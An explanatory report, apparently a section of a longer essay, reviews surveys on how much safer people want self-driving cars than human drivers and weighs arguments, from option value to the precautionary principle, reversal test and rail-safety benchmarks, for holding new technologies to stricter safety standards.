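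In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed people in parks, shopping malls and other public places in South Korea and China. They randomly assigned each person to consider either human driving or self-driving, and showed them a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. For each rate, the person chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers did not ask anyone how much safer a self-driving car should be. They analysed answers from 549 Koreans and 499 Chinese.

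Liu and colleagues counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve showing how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose. They then read the curve backwards to find the death rate that a given share would accept. Dividing the rate for human driving by the rate for self-driving gives the ratio. For half of respondents, the results were:

| Road deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
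| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual rate | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Acceptable from human driving | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Acceptable from self-driving | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Human rate divided by self-driving rate | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues averaged the ratio over acceptance levels from 30 to 80 percent and got 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The demand was weaker for lesser harms. The average ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

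The table also shows that respondents found the current risk of human driving unacceptable. The actual death rate was about eight times what half of the Koreans would accept from human drivers, and about 90 times what half of the Chinese would. So "four to five times as safe" compares the death rates that respondents would accept from human drivers and from self-driving cars, both of which are far below the actual rate. A self-driving car five times as safe as today's Korean drivers would cause 1.7 deaths per 100,000, still nearly eight times what half of the Koreans said they would accept from self-driving cars.

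The absolute figures are hard to take literally. As Liu and colleagues acknowledged, people struggle with very small numbers, and someone who finds one death in 100,000 hard to accept may say the same about one in a million. The ratio is more trustworthy because both groups had the same difficulty. But the self-driving group also read that self-driving vehicles would do all daily transport in future, so some of them may have been objecting to losing the choice of whether to use one.

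Liu and colleagues tested the ratio in another way. They told 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver, and compared their answers with those of an earlier group who had read about an average human taxi driver. Acceptance of the risk was 4.6 on a ten-point scale in both groups, and they were about equally willing to ride. A fivefold advantage was therefore enough to close the gap, but a smaller one may also have been enough, because the researchers didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

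### Safer than the average driver

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how much safety they require, in three studies with 4,566 participants in total. In the first study, of 1,745 people, half considered a self-driving car from a ride-hailing company, and the other half considered a human driver from a company that published its drivers' safety records. Participants used a slider to choose the minimum share of the average driver's accidents that the car or driver would have to avoid before they would ride.

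Only 11 percent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10 percent of accidents, which would make it about 1.1 times as safe as the average driver. Few would accept a human driver who was only slightly better than average, either. When the car or the human driver avoided 75 or 90 percent of accidents, making them four or ten times as safe as average, significantly fewer people would accept the car than the human.

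The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. Shariff and colleagues took this as an example of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. The safer people thought their own driving was, the safer they wanted the car to be.

That answer is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has 11. The average is two, so nine of the ten are better than average, and if everyone drove like them, there would be half as many accidents. Those nine would be sensible to refuse a car that is 10 percent safer than average, because it would be more dangerous than driving themselves.

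The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people to rank themselves against other American drivers. Only half of drivers can be in the top half, however unevenly accidents are distributed among them. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers, so many respondents must have been wrong. The wording was confusing, though, because it explained safety as a reduction in the chance of dying but then asked for a rank among drivers.

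Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found much the same in an American online sample. Most drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would buy one, feel reasonably safe riding in one, or allow them on public roads. The answer about public roads concerns what other people may do, so it is closer to a view on regulation than a refusal to ride is.

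### Correcting drivers' opinion of themselves

If people demand so much from self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving, they should demand less when they see themselves more modestly. Shariff and colleagues tested this in their third study by telling half of the 1,925 participants about the better-than-average effect, with driving safety as one example. All participants then ranked their own driving and said how safe a driver or a self-driving car would have to be.

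People who received the lesson ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for those who did not. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not detectably less from self-driving cars. Overall, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent.

This weakens the explanation based on inflated self-assessment. Inflated self-assessment may still explain why people are particular about who drives them, but the experiment gives no evidence that it explains why they demand more safety from machines than from human drivers. The earlier correlation could have arisen partly because some people set every slider further to the right. However, a 2024 American study by Agarwal and De Freitas supports the self-assessment explanation. It found that people preferred less automation for themselves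 than for others, and attributed this to participants' high opinion of their own driving.

### Control, distrust and algorithm aversion

Losing control over the risk is at most part of the reason people demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers, because a passenger in an ordinary taxi isn't driving either. In Shariff and colleagues' studies, and in two further experiments by Liu and colleagues, both groups imagined being passengers, and people still preferred the human driver. Lack of control also doesn't always lead people to ask for more safety. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought passengers had little control over the risks of commercial aviation, but said that flying could be somewhat riskier than it is.

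In two experiments on trust and fear, Liu and colleagues asked 292 students in China, and then 273 in South Korea, to imagine riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car (a self-driving taxi in the Korean version). The text described both as being as safe as the average human driver. The students trusted the machine less than the taxi driver, feared it more and were less willing to accept the risk. In the Chinese group, trust averaged 6.4 out of 10 for the taxi driver and 5.4 for the car.

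In a statistical analysis, lower trust accounted for much of the lower acceptance of risk, but fear did not. When Liu and colleagues asked the Korean students whether they would want to ride, trust and fear both mattered, and fear mattered more. Someone can find a risk acceptable in principle and still not want to ride. The experiments varied the vehicle but measured trust and fear without manipulating them, so they can't prove that raising trust would raise acceptance.

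The students' low trust is also ambiguous. They read that the car was as safe as the average driver, and then said they trusted its driving less. Some may have doubted the figure and wanted better evidence of safety, which is a demand about the burden of proof. Others may have believed it but wanted less harm from a machine than from a person. A regulator could satisfy the first group with a convincing safety record, but would have to require a safer car to satisfy the second.

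Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs at least as well as a human. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, for example in forecasting students' performance. In a later study, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its answers even slightly. Applied to cars, the term mostly names the preference for a human driver without explaining its cause.

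The aversion isn't universal, either. In the first two studies by Shariff and colleagues, more people would ride with a machine than with a human at the lowest levels of safety. In the second study, 19 people would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst drivers in the country, while only one would ride with a human that bad. Shariff and colleagues guessed that these people were enthusiasts who wanted to try the technology regardless of its safety record.

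### New, or just a machine?

None of these experiments separates the effect of being a machine from the effect of being new, because a self-driving car is both. Researchers could separate them by also asking about machines that people have used for decades, such as automatic lifts. If people demanded extra safety only from recent machines, novelty would be the better explanation, and the demand would probably fade as the machines became familiar.

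It can be reasonable to react more strongly to accidents in a new technology. Slovic and colleagues argued that an accident, besides doing harm, gives information about future trouble. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later cancers, but it changed the whole American nuclear industry. Similarly, a crash by one self-driving car may reveal a fault in every car that runs the same software, while we learn almost nothing new about human drivers from a crash by one drunk driver.

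People's reactions can still be out of proportion. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. About 37,000 people died on American roads that year, and as Shariff and colleagues noted, none of the other deaths received nearly as much attention. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018.

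They also pointed to betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect. In one experiment, people chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2 percent chance of not working. The second had a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. Participants chose the first, although it left them less well protected. A company that sells its cars as a way to prevent crashes may therefore provoke more anger when one crashes.

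### Blame after a crash

Some research seems to point the other way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for the death of a pedestrian hit by a car that a human and a machine drove together. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less than when it alone had made a mistake. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would react too mildly to faults in automated cars.

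This is good evidence that people don't always judge machines more harshly. But it concerns blame for a particular crash, and someone who blames the human driver may still not want the machine on the road. The cars in the study also had a human who could be blamed, unlike a driverless taxi. An earlier study by Liu and two other colleagues found that people judged a crash involving a self-driving car to be more severe and less acceptable than an equivalent crash involving a conventional car.

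### Dissatisfaction with human drivers

If people compared the risk from AI drivers with the risk from human drivers, those who thought local driving was getting worse should be keener on AI drivers. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, tested this with a nationally representative survey by the Pew Research Center. In 2024, 49 percent of Americans told Pew that people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. Concern about local driving went with a slightly better opinion of AI as a driver. But it also went with less enthusiasm for AI in general, which lowered that opinion, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

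*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) used answers from 5,255 people in the same survey and found that those who worried more about AI also saw greater dangers on the road. Their view of whether AI or a human drives better was related to trust, not to how worried they were. Both studies measured everything at a single point in time, so they can't show cause and effect. They suggest that telling people how dangerous human drivers are won't necessarily win them over to machines, since some may come away more worried about both.

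### Beyond driving

Recent surveys on other uses of AI provide much less evidence about how safe people think the technology needs to be. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) reports a survey about using generative AI to help resolve legal conflicts. On five-point scales, respondents rated the severity of the risk at 3.0 and its magnitude at 3.6, meaning a moderate harm that could affect many people. These ratings don't show whether respondents would accept the same risk from a human lawyer.

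Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Most knew about failures that appear in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as how developers collect their data. This limits what any survey of acceptable risk can show, because people can't say how much they would accept of a harm they have never heard of. The gap in awareness also means that the four-to-five ratio for cars shouldn't be applied to chatbots, since everyone understands road deaths and somebody counts them.

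### Do people act on what they say?

Shariff and colleagues ran their third study in May 2018, when hardly anybody could hail a driverless taxi. They warned that real behaviour could differ greatly from participants' answers, and mentioned anecdotes of passengers who were nervous at first, soon relaxed, and then perhaps trusted the car too much. They also thought companies might attract more riders by promising a pleasant commute than by promising safety.

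Alphabet said in April 2025 that its subsidiary Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless taxis. This doesn't refute the surveys. The least demanding 11 percent of American adults are more than 25 million people, and they alone could fill a company's cars for years. Other passengers may believe that the cars already avoid most of the crashes humans have, in which case the service meets their demands. A better test would record how safe people want the cars to be and how safe they believe the cars are before a service reaches their city, and then see who rides.

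Ordinary cars are a clearer case of people not acting on their answers. Half of the Koreans in Liu and colleagues' survey said they would accept human driving only if it were about eight times safer, yet South Koreans still drive. They need to get to work, and few could avoid the roads altogether. If driverless taxis become as cheap and useful as cars are now, people may tolerate them too, without ever saying the risk is acceptable.

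Ridership also leaves out people who share the road with self-driving cars but never ride in them. These people can't avoid the risk by declining a ride. Even so, according to Rafe and Das, a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. One possible reason is that pedestrians and cyclists have no control over human drivers either.

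## Is it defensible to demand more safety of the new?

The people Liu and colleagues surveyed would accept only about a fifth to a quarter as many deaths from self-driving cars as from human drivers, but that doesn't show that they are right. A regulator can be stricter with a new product by demanding better evidence about it or by allowing it to do less harm. Most arguments for strictness support demanding better evidence more than they support allowing less harm.

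### A ten-year example

Suppose an old product kills 10 people a year. Its replacement has a 95 percent chance of killing 5 a year and a 5 percent chance of killing 150. The expected number is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 150 = 12.25 a year, so the replacement is worse on average although it is very probably better. Over ten years, the regulator's options lead to these deaths:

| Policy | If the new product kills 5 a year | If it kills 150 a year | Expected total |
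| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the old product | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Approve the new one irreversibly | 50 | 1,500 | 122.5 |
| Try it on 1% of the market for a year, then choose | 55 | 101 | 57.3 |
| Approve it fully, with a chance to reverse after a year | 50 | 240 | 59.5 |

Under the last two policies, the regulator learns after a year which product is less deadly and uses it for the other nine. Being able to reverse full approval saves 63 lives, and running a trial instead saves only about two more.

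How quickly the regulator learns the truth matters almost as much. If it takes five years, expected deaths rise to about 76 with the trial and 87.5 with full approval. If it takes seven, full approval leads to 101.5 expected deaths, slightly more than never approving the product.

The choice between the trial and full approval depends on how likely the deadly version is. If its probability is 2 percent, full approval with a chance to reverse leads to 53.8 expected deaths and the trial to 55.9, because the trial keeps nearly everyone on the old product for a year. The two policies lead to the same number of expected deaths when the probability is about 3.4 percent, because the new product's expected toll then equals the old one's.

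A trial on 1 percent of the market might not show which version the product is, however. The deadly version would kill only 1.5 people on average during the trial, and if the deaths are independent, there is a 22 percent chance that it would kill nobody. A regulator who rejected the product if anyone died in the trial, and otherwise approved it irreversibly, would expect about 73 deaths over the ten years. In a trial on 10 percent of the market, the deadly version would kill about 15 people and the safer version would probably kill none. The regulator would then almost always make the right decision, and the expected total would fall to about 57.5 deaths.

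### New risks are less well known

Bostrom and Ord (2006) pointed out in *The Reversal Test*, an article on human enhancement, that uncertainty favours leaving things as they are only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. This weakens a common argument for strictness, which is that regulators should insist on a wider margin of safety for new products because they know less about them and are more likely to be surprised. A new product may also turn out to be safer than expected. If it is equally likely to kill 5 or 15 people a year, its expected toll is the same as that of an old product known to kill 10.

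Bad surprises from a new product are often larger than good ones when the old product is already fairly safe. If the old product kills 10 people a year, a replacement can save at most 10 lives a year, but there may be no such limit on how many people it could kill. If the old product kills 10,000 a year, a replacement could turn out to save many more lives. Not knowing a new product's risks is therefore a better reason for caution about a new sweetener than about a replacement for cigarettes.

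Ignorance is also a problem because companies can often choose how much to find out. Sachs argued that when the government has to prove a product dangerous, the maker gains by not investigating. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls this "strategic ignorance". Under the American chemicals law of 1976, only about 15 percent of the notices for new chemicals contained any health and safety information. If the maker has to prove safety before selling, it can profit from doing the research.

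This is a good reason to demand evidence, but it applies to untested old products too, because years of use provide evidence only if somebody has kept track of the harm. By 2011 basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had brought to the American market. Sachs wrote that the exemption for older chemicals had "no basis in toxicology".

### Some decisions cannot be undone

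*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows why a decision-maker should be more careful about an irreversible step, such as developing natural land. An owner who waits can still preserve the land after learning that it is more valuable undeveloped, but the same information is useless to an owner who has already built on it. The OECD defines quasi-option value, often shortened to option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain and can expect to learn more.

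Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, wrote the option value of waiting as *V̂*(0) − *V**(0). *V̂*(0) is the expected benefit of waiting if the decision-maker will use the new information, and *V**(0) is the expected benefit if they will not. In the ten-year example, suppose another country will use the new product for a year while the regulator watches. If the regulator waits, 57.25 lives are lost in total. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would keep the old product throughout, and 100 lives would be lost. The option value of waiting is the difference, 42.75 lives.

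Option value doesn't always justify delay, as Arrow and Fisher recognised. If the regulator could learn nothing by waiting, it should approve the product irreversibly whenever the chance of the deadly version was below 3.4 percent. If it would learn the truth by waiting a year, it should approve immediately only when that chance was below about 0.36 percent. The prospect of learning makes the right standard almost ten times as strict, but below 0.36 percent, waiting a year would be expected to lose more lives than it saved.

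The argument changes if nobody can learn about the product without using it. Fisher and Hanemann called this dependent learning, and agreed with their critics that it strengthens the case for some early use. An oil company may have to drill a few wells to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the plants on a piece of land without anyone building on it. How much early use is worthwhile depends on how much the first small amount reveals, so a trial can be better than a ban or full approval.

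Option value depends on whether the decision is reversible. Deaths are irreversible whichever product causes them, so their permanence favours neither the old product nor the new one. The regulator needs to know whether withdrawing the new product would stop the harm. Withdrawing a chemical that stays in drinking water for decades would not. Withdrawal can also become politically impossible, as Wansley feared, once an industry has enough customers and lobbyists.

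### One fault in every copy

Suppose each of 1,000 machines has a 1 percent chance of killing someone this year. If their failures are independent, about 10 people will die, and almost certainly no more than 25. Now suppose the machines share a fault that has a 1 percent chance of appearing in all of them at once. The expected number of deaths is still 10, but there is a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths.

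Regulators have reason to treat a thousand machines failing at once as worse than the same number failing independently. A thousand casualties in a day can overwhelm hospitals, and if every machine has failed, there may be nothing left to do their job. A good safety record is also weaker evidence, because a year without failures counts as roughly a thousand tests if the machines fail independently, but may count as closer to one if the same trigger would make them all fail.

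In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small group of customers first, it would probably have found the fault before most customers received it.

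A shared design can also make faults quicker to fix. Once engineers find a fault in a driverless car, they may be able to correct it in every car overnight, whereas no government can retrain all its drivers so quickly. Old products can share a design too. The risk that many copies will fail at once is therefore a good reason to release a product in stages and to keep a single design from taking over a market. It justifies a lower limit on each copy's average risk only if the simultaneous failure would be so large that averages are a poor guide.

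### Safety is cheaper to build in early

Suppose a safety feature prevents one death for every 10,000 units, and costs $200 a unit if engineers include it in the original design but $2,000 if they add it later. Preventing a death then costs $2 million in new units and $20 million in old ones. A regulator who will spend up to $10 million to prevent a death should require the feature only in new units. The rule looks stricter for new products, although the regulator values every life equally.

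This argument justifies a difference in allowed harm, which the argument from ignorance doesn't. But it applies equally to a new unit of a familiar technology, such as a coal plant, so it depends on the unit still being at the design stage. The regulator must also count the people who keep the old product longer because the new one costs $200 more.

It also assumes that the regulator knows which feature to require. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in which society can easily change a technology while it is young but doesn't yet know what will go wrong. By the time the problems are obvious, the technology is hard to change. A detailed early rule based on a wrong guess may only outlaw the better design. Early rules are most useful when they keep later changes easy, for example by requiring makers to record accidents and to design products they can repair or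 recall.

### People who would otherwise have lived

A safer product usually kills some people who would have survived with the old one. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky and drove into it, killing the driver. ANSI, a standards organisation, noted on its blog that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. It added that driverless cars would shrink the set of people killed but also "move the set", changing who dies.

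Do the new victims have a complaint that outweighs the larger number of lives saved? Many philosophers who have studied this question are contractualists, who hold that a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. On the *ex ante* version, we judge a rule by each person's prospects before anything happens. If the new product reduces everyone's yearly risk of death from 10 to 5 in a million, nobody has grounds to reject it. On the *ex post* version, we judge a rule by what happens to people, and someone killed by the new product can object that they would otherwise have lived. But the larger number of people it saves would have had the same objection to the old product.

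Philosophers have found problems with both versions. Suikkanen argued in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the *ex ante* view can permit objectionable rules and gives moral importance to irrelevant facts about who people are, while the *ex post* view gives implausible answers about some risks that benefit society. He proposed counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. John (2014) argued in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that the *ex ante* view captures many of our intuitions about whether to save the greater number or those most at risk, but may not fit all of them.

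A new technology that kills different people than the old one is harder to defend when it also shifts risk from one group to another. Suppose the old product kills 8 users and 2 bystanders a year, and the new one kills 1 user and 4 bystanders. Total deaths fall by half, but the bystanders' risk doubles and they get nothing in return. They can object on either version of contractualism. This supports a separate limit on the risk to bystanders, or compensation for them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines when people can justify such risky but beneficial activities to one another.

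Consent is another difficulty. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), presents two medical analogies. A neurosurgeon argued that driverless cars had reached the point at which doctors end a trial early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. A writer with a book on driverless cars objected that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway.

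A drug company can make a version of that excuse, because trial overseers compare deaths among the treated patients with deaths in the control group. But those patients agreed to take part in the trial, while pedestrians near a driverless car never agreed to its risks. They never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, so their lack of consent can't by itself justify keeping the old risk. Since a city can't ask every pedestrian, the best substitute for consent is probably a public decision made with honest information about who would face more risk.

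### Substitution and the cost of delay

Critics of stricter standards for new technologies, such as Huber, reply that people die when these standards keep out safer substitutes. Huber argued that newer products are generally safer, and that "public" risks, which come from mass-produced or centralised technologies such as vaccines, are generally smaller than "private" ones, such as those of a wood stove at home. In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier (1990) were sceptical of the policies he drew from this, and noted that the spread of a risk across places, groups and generations also matters.

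Even if newer products are usually safer, approving them all can increase total harm. Suppose a regulator approves 100 products like the one in the ten-year example and, as the odds predict, 95 turn out safer than the products they replace. Together the 100 new products will kill 95 × 5 + 5 × 150 = 1,225 people a year, compared with 1,000 for the old ones. Huber's argument therefore needs a premise about how large the rare disasters are, as well as one about how often new products are better.

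The harm from delay is easiest to see when the old product kills many people. The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* estimates that delaying driverless cars by a year would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 American deaths, about a quarter to a half of all deaths on American roads in a year. Its author concluded that anyone proposing rules that might cause delay should have to consider these deaths.

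That conclusion is reasonable, but the estimate assumes that the cars will be much safer and that a year's delay now would push back their whole spread by a year. If manufacturers would take decades to replace the existing cars anyway, they might make up some of the lost time later. A rushed launch that ended in a scandal could also delay the technology longer than a careful launch would.

A regulator can compare the lives that waiting would be expected to lose with the lives it would be expected to save. In the ten-year example, a year's wait has a 95 percent chance of losing 5 lives and a 5 percent chance of saving 140. The expected loss is 4.75 lives and the expected saving is 7, so the wait is worthwhile if it reveals which product is better. If the old product killed 20 people a year instead of 10, the expected loss would be 14.25 lives and the expected saving 6.5, and the regulator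 should approve the new product immediately, provided it could still reverse the decision.

### Does precaution forbid every course?

Precautionary principles, which have weak and strong versions, are the best-known general defence of strictness. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak one, which says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm even if some causes and effects remain unproven, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

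The American law professor Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but thinks the strong one is useless. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he argued that the strong version forbids every course, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead to more coal burning.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, gave the American limit on arsenic in drinking water as another example. In the worst case, leaving the limit at 50 parts per billion would cause more than 100 deaths a year. Lowering it to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But by one estimate, every $7 million in regulatory costs causes one death by making people poorer, so the tighter limit could cause nearly 30 deaths. Other estimates are $15 million and $50 million per death, and Sunstein acknowledged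 that researchers dispute whether the effect exists.

Sunstein suggested that many people find the strong principle helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, believe that nature is kind, and fear dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to neglect how unlikely a harm is and overlook the side effects of preventing it.

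Sachs replied that Sunstein had attacked a caricature of the strong precautionary principle. Sunstein's version requires regulation of any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sachs's version presumes that a product or activity should be regulated if it poses a *serious* threat, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat, and lets the maker overcome that presumption. The legislature decides what the maker must prove. It could require proof that the benefits exceed the harms, in which case the maker would carry out a cost-benefit test instead of the government.

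Sachs also gave examples to show that trade-offs need not stop governments from regulating. Every US state requires doctors to have licences, even though this limits their number and 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health workers. An international treaty bans the pesticide DDT but lets countries register to use it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The EU's REACH regulation bars companies from selling some of the most hazardous chemicals after a set date, unless they win an authorisation by showing, among other things, that the benefits outweigh the costs.

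This answers the charge that strong precaution is incoherent, because a rule about who must prove what doesn't forbid every course of action. Sachs agreed that the principle doesn't settle which threats are serious enough or what counts as proof, so a legislature must still decide both. He would reserve the principle for serious threats that lawsuits, insurance and later regulation can't handle. He wouldn't apply it to surgery or skydiving, where people accept the risk, or to natural disasters, where no company can bear the burden.

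Sachs's principle also gives little support to leniency towards old products, because he wanted makers to prove that the most hazardous chemicals already on sale were safe. He also argued that legislators need not give a speculative side effect of regulation as much weight as a documented harm. He was writing about a ban on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic toys, where the documented harm came from the product already in use. When a new product would replace one documented to kill people, the same reasoning favours approval, because the new product's risk is more speculative.

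### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offered a test for status quo bias, which they defined as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cited a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a reliable supply and others a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 percent of each group preferred their own arrangement, and about 6 percent preferred the other group's.

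The Reversal Test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, they have to explain why the present level can't be improved. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. A quantity can usually take many values, and a small change in either direction would make things worse at very few of those values. It would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

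For example, we could ask someone who opposes letting machines do more of the driving whether we should let them do less, perhaps by removing automatic emergency braking from cars. If the person rejects both changes, they need to explain what is special about the present amount. There can be good explanations. Bostrom and Ord mentioned the cost of making the change, which may be why the United States has not gone metric, and the risk that it could turn out badly. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argued that they had missed another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

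Bostrom and Ord designed the Double Reversal Test to deal with such explanations. Suppose bad weather raises the old product's toll from 10 to 15 deaths a year, and we switch to a new product that causes only 10. Later the weather improves, and the new product's toll falls to 5. Nobody would want to go back to the old product and its 10 deaths. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, if we wouldn't go back, we should have been willing to switch even if the weather had never changed.

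The Double Reversal Test works well against someone who rejects the new product despite knowing that it kills half as many people, but less well against someone who rejects it because they don't know how many it kills. By the time the weather improves, society has had years of experience with the product, so the people who refuse to go back know more about its safety than they did when they first had to choose. Bostrom and Ord avoided this difficulty by assuming that the treatment they discussed was medically safe. A regulator usually can't assume that about a new product.

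### Do owners and users of old products deserve leniency?

Owners of old products may argue that they bought them lawfully and shouldn't have to pay because the rules have changed. Revesz and Lienke answer that investors should expect laws to change. This is more convincing for a power company than for a nurse who drives an old car to work. She may have no other way to get there, and a new car might cost her a year's wages. Someone with an old medical implant might need surgery to replace it.

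*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* compares using an ordinary car, when a driverless one is available, to driving drunk rather than sober. It also argues that a ban on making, selling and buying new ordinary cars would become justified, for reasons similar to those for compulsory vaccination. The comparison with drunk driving is reasonable if the driverless car is much safer for other people and everyone can get one. But buying a new car costs much more than staying sober or getting vaccinated. A ban that covers only new ordinary cars could also lead people to keep their old ones longer, as Gruenspecht found with stricter emission standards.

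Whether a claim to leniency is fair depends on who leniency would harm. Someone who keeps using an old ladder mainly endangers himself, but someone who runs an old coal plant endangers the neighbours, and the cost of a new plant doesn't justify making them breathe the smoke indefinitely. The nurse can fairly ask for time and for help with the price of a safer car. If the government pays part of that price, it meets her claim without asking other people to bear the danger, and she has less reason to keep the old car.

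### When a stricter standard is justified, and when it should lapse

A regulator has good reason to hold back a new product if it might be much more harmful than the old one, if withdrawing it later would be slow or ineffective, and if somebody will use the delay to study how harmful it is. Without that research, the delay has no option value, and the regulator must compare the expected harm of the two products, giving extra weight to a disaster from which society couldn't recover. If faults would show up quickly and the regulator could act on them, a staged release is usually better than a long wait. If a disaster is also unlikely enough, full approval with monitoring is better still.

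A lower limit on harm from the new product needs a separate reason. For example, safety may cost less to build into the new product, it may put more risk on bystanders, or one fault in it could cause a catastrophe. Without such a reason, a lower limit can cause deaths by keeping a more dangerous old product in use, as in the hypothetical sweetener example.

Regulators should stop demanding extra evidence about a new product once they know about as much about it as about the old one. A legislature could set a date in advance when the burden of proof would shift from the maker, who must justify selling the product, to the regulator, who must justify any remaining restriction. A year or two might be enough to detect accidents that happen immediately, but detecting a cancer that takes decades to develop would take much longer. A complete ban for that long could cause more deaths than it prevented,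 so the regulator might allow limited use and follow the users' health. If the regulator keeps a lower limit on harm for the new product after the date, it should apply the same limit to the old product as soon as owners can reasonably meet it.

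## What can an acceptable level of harm be measured against?

To set a limit on harm, a regulator needs something to compare the harm with. Railways, aviation, medicine and the courts use different benchmarks, and a product can pass one and fail another.

Suppose a company offers computerised advice on a question that people now ask human advisers. Each customer asks once a year. The service is wrong in 2% of cases, a rival program in 1.5%, human advisers in 3% and a competent adviser in 1%. Errors do $200 of harm on average, counting the one in 100,000 that kills someone. The company could halve its errors by paying someone $3 a case to check the answers, which would prevent $2 of harm per case. In the table, *R* is the product's risk, *C* is the cost of a further safety measure and *H* is the harm it would prevent.

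| Benchmark | Test | A field that uses it | The invented service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of what is replaced (GAMAB) | *R* ≤ average risk of what it replaces | French urban rail | Passes, 2% against 3% |
| Competent human | *R* ≤ risk with a competent person | Negligence law | Fails, 2% against 1% |
| Best available alternative | *R* ≤ lowest risk on offer | Medical research | Fails, 2% against 1.5% |
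| Fraction of background mortality (MEM) | Yearly risk of death ≤ 1 in 100,000 | German rail | Passes, at 1 in 5 million |
| Fixed failure rate | *R* ≤ 1 in a billion per hour | Aviation | Fails 200-fold, if the limit covers fatal errors per case |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Add the measure unless *C* > *kH*, with *k* above 1 | British rail | Must add the check, if *k* is 3 |
| Cost-benefit balance | Add the measure if *C* < *H* | US federal regulation | Need not add the check |

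### Comparison with people and existing products

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". French law calls it GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. According to a guide by STRMTG, the French government's safety service for urban rail and cable cars, a 2003 decree required any new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as existing systems that provide comparable services. Because only the overall level matters, a driverless metro may have more door accidents if it has few enough collisions to make up for them. France now applies the rule to automated road transport too, as STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains.

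As with drivers, a few very bad advisers can raise the average error rate well above that of most advisers. If nine in ten advisers err in 1% of cases and the tenth errs in 21%, the service beats the 3% average but does worse than nine of the ten. A regulator who used the competent adviser as the benchmark would avoid approving a service that is worse than most advisers, but would also deny it to the tenth adviser's customers, who need it most.

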